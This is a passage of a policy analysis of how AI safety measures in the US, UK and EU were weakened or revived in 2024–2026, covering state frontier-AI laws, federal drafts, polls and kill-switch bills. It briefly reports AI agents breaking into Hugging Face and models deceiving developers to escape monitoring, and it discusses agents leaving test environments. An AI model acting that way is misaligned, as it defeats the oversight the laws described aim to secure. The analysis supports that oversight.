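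The order did not deter most states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, found that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before. It also found no sign that the White House had enforced the order by going to court or withholding money. That is hard to reconcile with the Colorado case, unless joining another party's lawsuit doesn't count as going to court.

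### What the states enacted on frontier models

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter safety bill in 2024 but signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold in Biden's order, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, a cyberattack or other serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

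Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. It must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using its models internally, which the EU's rules barely cover. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. This makes promises like the ones companies gave in Seoul enforceable in the state. However, each company still decides what to promise, and the maximum fine for each violation is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales.

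New York's legislature went further when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, within days of Trump's order, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The amendments they adopted in 2026 brought most of the act into line with SB 53.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as passed in June 2025 | New York, RAISE as amended in 2026 |
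|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties? | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million |
| What must they publish? | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety protocol, with redactions | Safety framework; report on each new model |
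| How soon must they report incidents? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Can the law forbid a release? | No | Yes, if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Replaced before it applied | 1 January 2027 |

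The most serious loss for controlling extreme risk was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was the closest any of these states came to the power to halt deployment that Bengio and colleagues had asked for. The amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%. The change from spending to revenue matters too, because a well-funded laboratory can train a very powerful model before it earns much revenue. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Since the stronger text never took effect, the amendments weakened a proposal rather than rolling back an existing protection.

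The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 exposed a gap in SB 53. The act requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not physically hurt anyone, so OpenAI could probably have argued that it had nothing to report.

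Illinois's SB 315 builds on the California and New York laws by adding independent audits, which neither law requires. From 2028, developers of large frontier models must have an auditor check every year whether they follow their own safety policies. These audits are required by law, unlike those in the White House accord. But because the auditors check only whether a company follows its policies, they cannot object that the policies are too weak. The bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes. Its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threats, telling the Associated Press that Illinois was "pretty independent."

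California followed with its own laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The auditors' independence is in doubt as long as developers choose and pay them.

### The federal drafts of 2026

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March 2026 and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard." On 1 July, almost four months after Trump's deadline, the FTC invited comments on a draft of the policy statement he had ordered. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the draft treats a law like Colorado's as pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. Bullock had also noted that Colorado's original law did not require any AI system to produce a false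 answer.

Two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act in a discussion draft of 4 June. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, the largest developers would have undergone audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states wrote that the industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court.

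On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with the Republican Scott Franklin and others. It covers developers of models above 10^26 operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's duties, which grow with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that use AI and enforce general laws.

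Unlike the moratorium, the FRONTIER Act would replace state duties with federal ones. A developer in Texas would have to report incidents to the federal government whether or not it did business in California. The risk is that states could not impose stricter duties if Congress set the federal ones too low or failed to update them.

### One national rule or fifty

The best argument for a single rule is that the dangers are national. A model that helps someone make a pathogen in Ohio threatens people in every state, and federal agencies have classified knowledge about weapons that state emergency offices lack. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that even Fiefia, who defends state legislation, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. There is also a democratic objection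 to letting California's legislature set terms for companies and users across the country.

Industry groups stress the cost of complying with many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, cites online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but limit the personal data they may keep to do so. The association also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

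These complaints apply much more to consumer laws than to frontier laws. A start-up with little revenue is exempt from most of California's SB 53, and New York rewrote its act to resemble that law. The companies with the main duties have annual revenue of at least $500 million and already publish safety frameworks.

Opponents of pre-emption also reply that there is no national rule to prefer over the state laws. MultiState made this point about Trump's order, whose title refers to a "national policy framework" that did not exist. A year later, there are still no binding federal duties on frontier developers, because the federal schemes of 2026 are voluntary. Until Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act, overriding the state laws would leave these companies with no American rules written for frontier models. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress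 for both federal safety oversight and continued state oversight, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum, overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. She also wants wider incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

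A floor would protect SB 53 only where the California law is at least as strict as the federal one, and someone would have to decide whether it is. If SB 53 were stricter on internal use but weaker on audits, for example, a court could compare the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time. A floor also might not solve the problem for Schruers's association, since companies could still face different rules in different states.

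The Justice Department may have changed course too. On 5 November it announced a new task force that takes over the department's "prior AI Task Force", according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. The new task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. If the prior one was the group that Trump created to sue states, the department no longer has a group devoted solely to that.

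The new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats cannot pass Trahan's version without Republican help, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Supporters of a ceiling now need Democratic votes just as much.

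## What drove the reversals

Trump's election was the main cause of the American reversals. The EU postponed its high-risk rules mostly because of worries about growth, which predated his return to office. Britain's delay is harder to explain, because the government that put off a law on frontier models had itself promised one.

Politicians may give the reasons that sound best in public, so their statements are weak evidence of their motives. Dates are more reliable, since a cause has to come before its effect. Comparing countries also helps, because a cause present in every country should have led each government to weaken similar measures, and mostly they didn't.

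### A change of government

Trump's actions fit the explanation that new leaders caused the reversals, because he acted soon after taking office and began with his predecessor's own measures. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, weeks after Biden signed the AI order, Trump promised to cancel it on his first day back in office, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party (2024) repeated the promise in its platform of 8 July 2024, complaining that the order "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas." Trump then revoked it together with dozens of other Biden orders, which suggests that he objected to it partly because it was Biden's, and not only because of its contents.

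A change of government explains almost none of the reversals elsewhere. Britain changed governments in July 2024, but the new government had promised stricter rules than the old one. Peter Kyle was still promising a law that November, then removed "safety" from the institute's name three months later. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay in 2025. Parties on the right gained seats in the 2024 European elections, which may have made the delay easier to pass, but the idea came from the Commission.

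### Rivalry with China and the DeepSeek release

DeepSeek's R1 model cannot explain Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order, because he had announced that decision more than a year earlier. The Chinese company released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order. R1 came close to the best American models at a much lower reported cost, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. By then Trump had also signed the order that replaced Biden's policy.

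General rivalry with China is a better explanation because it is older. The Washington Examiner reported in 2024 that critics of Biden's order had warned that it put American dominance over rivals like China at risk. This concern may have influenced Trump's advisers, but the platform's paragraph on AI does not mention China. Its complaints are about innovation and free speech.

DeepSeek probably mattered more for what came next. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a policy brief that the Delft researcher Roel Dobbe finished five days before the Paris summit, describes the American deregulation as already under way. It treats the new Chinese models as a challenge to the business case for huge American investments. Over the following months, officials and companies cited those models to argue against new rules.

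The administration used rivalry with China as a reason to relax rules on American developers, but applied that reasoning less consistently to chip sales. If rivalry had been the overriding motive, it should also have kept advanced chips away from China. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips there. A year later, Lau and colleagues report, members of both parties were criticising how his officials policed chip sales.

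### What companies asked for

If industry pressure drove the reversals, companies should have asked for them first, and governments should have done roughly what they asked. There is little evidence of this in the case of Biden's order. Fortune (2024) noted that Vance's ties with Silicon Valley figures who wanted less regulation had some influence on his views on AI. But the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump only in July 2024, seven months after he promised in Iowa to cancel the order. In October 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic joined a letter that asked Congress to give the US AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis.

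The White House invited comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan in February and March 2025, and more than 10,000 people and organisations responded. OpenAI cited DeepSeek and proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to keep the institute and strengthen its tests for national security risks. The administration attacked state laws and kept the testing, so all three companies got some of what they wanted. But the companies wrote after the revocation, and officials may have wanted the same things anyway.

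These differences make it misleading to treat "the industry" as one force. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. It found a broad range of attitudes to technology, which became more polarised after ChatGPT launched.

Lobbying records can show who met officials, what they wanted to discuss and how much they spent, but not what an official would have done without the meeting. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, added up technology companies' entries in the EU's transparency register and found that they spent €151 million a year on lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023. That is strong evidence of access, but the companies report their own spending, and the total covers every digital law, not just the AI Act.

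Anthropic's case shows that lobbying spending is a poor measure of effect on policy. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* cites a report that the company's lobbying bill had grown by about 511% during Trump's second term, to $1.1 million a month by late 2025. American lobbyists report their spending quarterly, so the monthly figure may be a mistake. Anthropic lobbied against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected, but many state officials from both parties also opposed it. The company also wanted federal oversight, but it got no binding rules in 2025.

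The European companies' letter of July 2025 is better evidence of influence, since four months later the Commission proposed about half of the pause they wanted. But the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules and not the duties for general-purpose models. The late technical standards explain that choice better than the letter does, because they affected only the high-risk rules.

In the United States, the clearest sign of industry influence came in 2026, after most of the reversals. The draft order that Trump declined to sign in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Companies argued that this would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. BGR reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

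### Growth in Europe and pressure from Washington

European leaders may have delayed the rules because they feared that regulation was holding back their own companies, or because they gave way to American threats over trade. Either motive would lead to lighter rules, so the two are easy to confuse, but the first should bring relief to European manufacturers, banks and software firms, and the second to the American companies that make most frontier models.

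The EU's choices fit the first prediction much better. It postponed the rules for products and sensitive uses, which affect many European firms, and kept the duties for powerful models. It also gave the AI Office more control over systems that large technology groups build on their own models. The timing also fits, because Mario Draghi published his report on competitiveness two months before Trump was elected. The Commission announced on the last day of the Paris summit that it would withdraw its liability proposal, but the announcement was part of a yearly work programme that officials had prepared well before Vance spoke there.

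The United States did put pressure on the EU. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had objected to the code of practice for general-purpose models, but independent experts completed the code that July anyway. In November, five days after the Commission proposed the delay, Howard Lutnick told European ministers in Brussels that they should relax their digital rules if they wanted lower steel tariffs. His demand came too late to have caused the proposal, though earlier threats may have helped officials who already wanted a delay.

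In Britain the two explanations are harder to separate. The government published a plan for economic growth through AI on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, and put growth in the headline of its announcement renaming the institute. In February the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the frontier bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Ministers never gave that reason publicly. The reason is plausible, since Britain wanted American investment and a trade deal, but unnamed sources are not enough to confirm it.

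### The case against the measures

Some critics thought the measures were simply bad policy. They had four main objections, and all of them have some force.

**Computing power is a poor proxy for danger.** DeepSeek supplied the best example. Engineers estimate the operations in a training run by multiplying three numbers: the parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of one), the tokens it trains on, and a factor of six. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which the company built R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

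6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about one-thirtieth of the threshold in Biden's order and one-third of the EU's. An American company could have trained a similar model without reporting it. But developers can calculate computing power in advance, and the American threshold was used only to determine who had to report, not which models were too dangerous to release. If it missed some models, officials could have added another way to cover them, such as a power like the European Commission's to designate smaller models. Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte chose the same figure as Biden's order, 10^26, for the FRONTIER Act in July 2026.

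**Biden stretched the Defense Production Act.** Congress passed the Act during the Korean War to secure military supplies, and Biden used it to demand regular reports on commercial software. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree" (R Street Institute, *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*). Defenders could reply that the Act lets the government collect information about industry, and that the Commerce Department had long used it for surveys. Thierer's point is still a good one, because Congress should vote on lasting duties for an industry. But it is an argument for passing a law, and Trump did not ask Congress to restore the reports.

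In February 2026 Trump's own defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to lift its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Tom's Hardware, the Act could in theory force the company to hand over its technology, a far greater demand than requiring a report.

**Compliance burdens small firms.** Vance said in July 2024 that AI rules would make it "actually harder for new entrants" to innovate, according to Improve the News (2024). David Sacks later accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture," meaning that it wanted rules that would hold back its competitors. This objection is weak against the American reporting duty, which had a threshold of 10^26 operations. At 40% of an H100 chip's capacity, that many operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at an assumed rent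 of $2 an hour, and a firm that can pay that much can afford to write a report. The objection is much stronger against the EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's original law, which covered many smaller companies. It would also have become stronger against the American threshold as computing got cheaper, unless officials had raised the threshold.

**"Safety" had come to include speech.** Biden's order listed "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws that red-teamers should look for, and Defense One (2024) noted that the order had already led to a rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes. Conservatives who distrusted officials' judgment about what counts as harmful had reason to worry that those officials would influence what chatbots could say. Fortune (2025) connects Trump's replacement order with Elon Musk's warnings about "woke AI." But the government could have dropped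 the parts about discrimination and kept the reports on weapons and cyberattacks. Britain did something similar when it removed bias and free speech from its institute's priorities but continued testing for dangerous abilities.

Someone who objected only to these faults would have fixed the reporting duty, but Trump abolished it and put no general replacement in place for sixteen months. The objections help explain why Republicans disliked the order, but not why they were content without a replacement.

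### Measures that were easy to undo

Trump revoked Biden's order in a day because a president can revoke an executive order without anyone's consent. The EU took eight months to amend its law and mostly changed the dates. Trump's order against state laws cancelled no statutes, although Colorado's legislature replaced its own law while the Justice Department was challenging it in court.

The measures' weak legal form explains how fast and how far governments could go in reversing them, but not why they decided to. Trump could have revoked Biden's national security memorandum just as easily, and there is no public sign that he did. No statute protected either testing institute, yet both survived.

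### Did voters ask for deregulation?

Americans elected a president who had promised to repeal the order, but probably few voted for him because of that promise. Fortune wrote in July 2024 that AI was not yet a top concern for voters. In a YouGov poll that September, 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

Later polls had similar results, although some of the sponsors had an interest in the answer. Demand Progress, which published *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), and the AI Policy Institute, whose poll appeared in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, both campaign for regulation. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which is mainly concerned with keeping the United States ahead of China, so its result is harder to dismiss as advocacy. The other polls in the table come from two polling companies, Change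 Research (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*) and Verasight (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026), and a university centre, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*). *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes the Annenberg sample.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
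|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults, nationally representative | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
| Demand Progress, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | "More government oversight, even if it means slower AI progress," or faster progress with less oversight? | 54% oversight, 23% speed, 23% unsure |
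| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 US adult citizens | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | 65% "too little" |
| Change Research, April 2026 | US voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | A majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Support for a "formal review process" for AI models | 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans, 63% of independents |
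| Verasight, July 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Should the federal government be able to block a risky system? | 80% in favour |

The wording of poll questions makes a large difference to the results. In the Demand Progress poll, 76% wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before release, but support for oversight fell to 54% when the question mentioned slower progress. These questions also did not describe the measures that governments reversed, such as reports on training runs. The polls are therefore good evidence that most Americans did not want less regulation, but weaker evidence that they wanted any particular rule.

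Agreement between the parties also has limits. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* includes a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters. Six in ten Democrats wanted the country to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

British opinion was similar. In a survey of about 3,500 people that the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes published in March 2025, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

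Politicians could ignore such views as long as few people based their votes on them. That had begun to change by the midterm elections of November 2026, when 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor," according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined AI with data centres, some of these voters may have been angry about a data centre near their home but unconcerned about biological weapons. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing against the Republicans.

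### One cause or several?

The table rates how well each explanation fits the main cases. The ratings are judgments, and "weak" means that the evidence is poor, not that the cause had no effect.

| Explanation | Biden's order | US institute | UK institute and bill | Paris agenda | EU high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of government | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Industry pressure | Weak | Weak; leading developers wanted to keep it | Unclear | Partial | Partial |
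| Rivalry with China, DeepSeek | Partial for rivalry, none for DeepSeek | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Worry about growth in Europe | Not applicable | Not applicable | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| US trade or diplomatic pressure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Objections on the merits | Partial | Weak | Partial, on bias | Partial, on the narrow agenda | Partial, on late standards |
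| Weak legal form | Made it quick | Made it easy | Made it easy | Made it easy | Did not apply |

No single explanation fits every reversal well. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) similarly write that the two renamings and the changing summit themes each had an independent cause, but that all of them moved public attention away from testing for catastrophic risks before release.

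The reversals were mostly independent of one another, but Trump's election changed the calculations of other governments. A British minister who wanted a law on frontier AI in 2025 had to consider how Washington would react, which had mattered much less a year earlier. Still, several of the changes had begun before Trump won. By then, the Paris summit's working group on governance had been meeting for seven months, and Draghi had already argued for lighter rules. With a different American president, Biden's order would probably have survived, but the wider agenda in Paris and some delay to the EU's rules would still have been likely.

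### Why Washington moved back towards testing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave about 40 companies access so they could fix their software first.

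Senior officials were worried about Anthropic's Mythos model before its release. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* reports that Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had questioned the heads of leading technology companies about the security of their models a week earlier. Mint's *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* describes a call in April in which Vance, alarmed partly by a White House briefing, told the executives that attacks using such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments could not handle them. Fourteen months earlier, in Paris, he had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety." TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that Bessent also called the heads of several large banks to Washington to discuss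 the danger.

The timing makes Mythos the most likely cause. Polls had shown support for safety rules since at least 2025, and scientists had warned about cyberattacks for years without persuading the administration. Mythos made the danger concrete, immediate and easy to show to officials already responsible for banks and networks. This also explains why the testing process in the June order covers only hacking, which was the danger officials had seen.

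Trump's advisers disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the planned oversight to drug approval. Sacks said on a podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat" and that he did not think it was one, if companies used AI to improve their defences. An early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. By May the review was voluntary and carried no penalties, as Lee (2026) points out in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*. Even so, objections by phone in the hours before the ceremony stopped Trump from signing the order. He said he did not want to undermine America's position in its competition with China, according to the Greek news site Insider. Mythos revived interest in testing, but industry pressure and the rivalry with China limited what the government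 could require.

Officials may have had motives besides safety. Some wanted first access to new models without the power to block their release. Tom's Hardware likens this to what the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic for its own purposes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after their dispute.

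The government's actions that summer support the suspicion that it wanted control as well as information. Trump had declined to authorise any mandatory licence for new models in his order of 2 June. But later that month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that users had got around their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). These interventions were much stronger than anything in Biden's order, but officials made them case by case, without rules published in advance.

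The administration still did not support general regulation. When Trump and the companies signed their accord in September, Vance still preferred working with AI developers to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In early December, Trump was still resisting anything that might hinder an industry he regards as vital to global competition and the stock market, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026). By then the pressure for binding rules was coming from Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, one of which has a Republican sponsor.

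## Which recommendations survived, one by one

Ten of the scientists' fourteen recommendations had at least a partial counterpart in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU on 19 January 2025. In December 2026, companies or governments were still acting on nine of the ten in some form, but the law required only six, all under EU law and none under US federal law. Governments had never adopted the other four recommendations.

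### Whistleblowers

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about their right to warn the public. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them silent. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because these laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the dangers the employees feared were not yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down only after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

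A useful law for these workers therefore has to protect warnings about dangers as well as reports of crimes. The EU's whistleblower directive does this indirectly. Since August 2026 it has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, which requires providers to mitigate systemic risk. An employee who reports that a company ignored such a risk is therefore probably reporting a breach. But an engineer in San Francisco would probably struggle to use the directive against an American employer who fired her.

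According to Sayidali and colleagues, California's SB 53 protects employees who warn about safety risks only if those risks meet the act's high threshold for a catastrophe. An employee who feared that a model could shut down one hospital's network might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) adds that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened other safeguards.

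The best American proposal, the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is still a bill. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Chuck Grassley of Iowa, who introduced it in May 2025. It would protect people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and courts have not limited it to catastrophes.

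In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December. Grassley also tried in late September to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the original bill as still pending on 5 November.

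The delay matters because employees often see problems first. In *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government.

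### Outside auditors

None of the laws in force in December 2026 appears to give outside auditors white-box access from the start of development. The European Commission can demand access to a model, but it is a regulator, not an independent auditor. The EU's code of practice calls for outside testers, but companies can decline to sign it. Illinois will not require audits until 2028.

The most promising step so far is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "embedded" access to its systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that he would match this. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's essay but made no similar commitment. Embedded evaluators could watch a model develop during training, which they can't do if they only test it shortly before release. How much they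 learn will depend on whether they can examine the weights, fine-tune the model and publish a critical finding without the company's permission.

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 813 and AB 1405 that month, setting up state systems for certifying independent evaluators and registering auditors. According to Lau and colleagues, these laws deal with the auditors' credentials, not with what a developer has to show them.

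Anthropic's draft federal bill would have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department regularly review each large developer and its models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If evaluators found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours. This would be a useful step beyond the White House accord, whose auditors report only to a committee of the company's board, which could keep bad news private.

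### Safety cases

No government in the three jurisdictions requires a safety case, but some companies choose to write them, or something similar. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that several leading developers mentioned safety cases in their risk frameworks. Some used them, or equivalent analysis, to justify the safeguards they chose when a model reached a particular level of capability. Adoption was limited, and experts disagreed about whether the method suited general-purpose AI.

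The update also reports that even leading firms often have no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents, a weakness that would undermine a safety case. If a developer claims that its agents cannot leave a test environment and one then does, the developer should work out which assumption was wrong and which other conclusions depended on it. Otherwise, the safety case still contains an argument that has been refuted. An OECD study of 20 organisations similarly found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls worked in practice.

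In September 2026, senators discussed moving part of the burden of proof to developers. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) describes a plan under which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The plan was weaker than the scientists' proposal because developers would have had to give proof only when asked. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable." The negotiators included the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

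### Licences and the power to halt development

No developer needs a licence to train a frontier model in any of the three jurisdictions. The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model covers only deployment, but the scientists also wanted governments to be able to stop development.

American politicians have proposed several versions of such a power since the break-in at Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes most of them.

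| Proposal | Who could stop a model? | In what circumstances? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | The commerce secretary | The developer's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Pending, with a revision under way |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | In private circulation |
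| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer, using a "kill switch" | The system becomes uncontrollable | Blocked from fast passage on 16 September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer, which must keep ways to shut its systems down | Not specified in WLRN's summary | Pending in the House |
| Plan by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Nobody would need to, because the law would ban "superintelligence" permanently | Not applicable | Announced in September |

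The two kill-switch bills would ensure that a company could turn off its model, but the company might not want to. John Kennedy, the Republican senator behind the Emergency Button Act, intended to leave the decision to the developer. Even so, Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected that an open-ended rule could apply to search engines and medical software. Paul's objection is a good reason to define "advanced AI" carefully, but the FRONTIER Act avoids most of the problem by covering only very large models.

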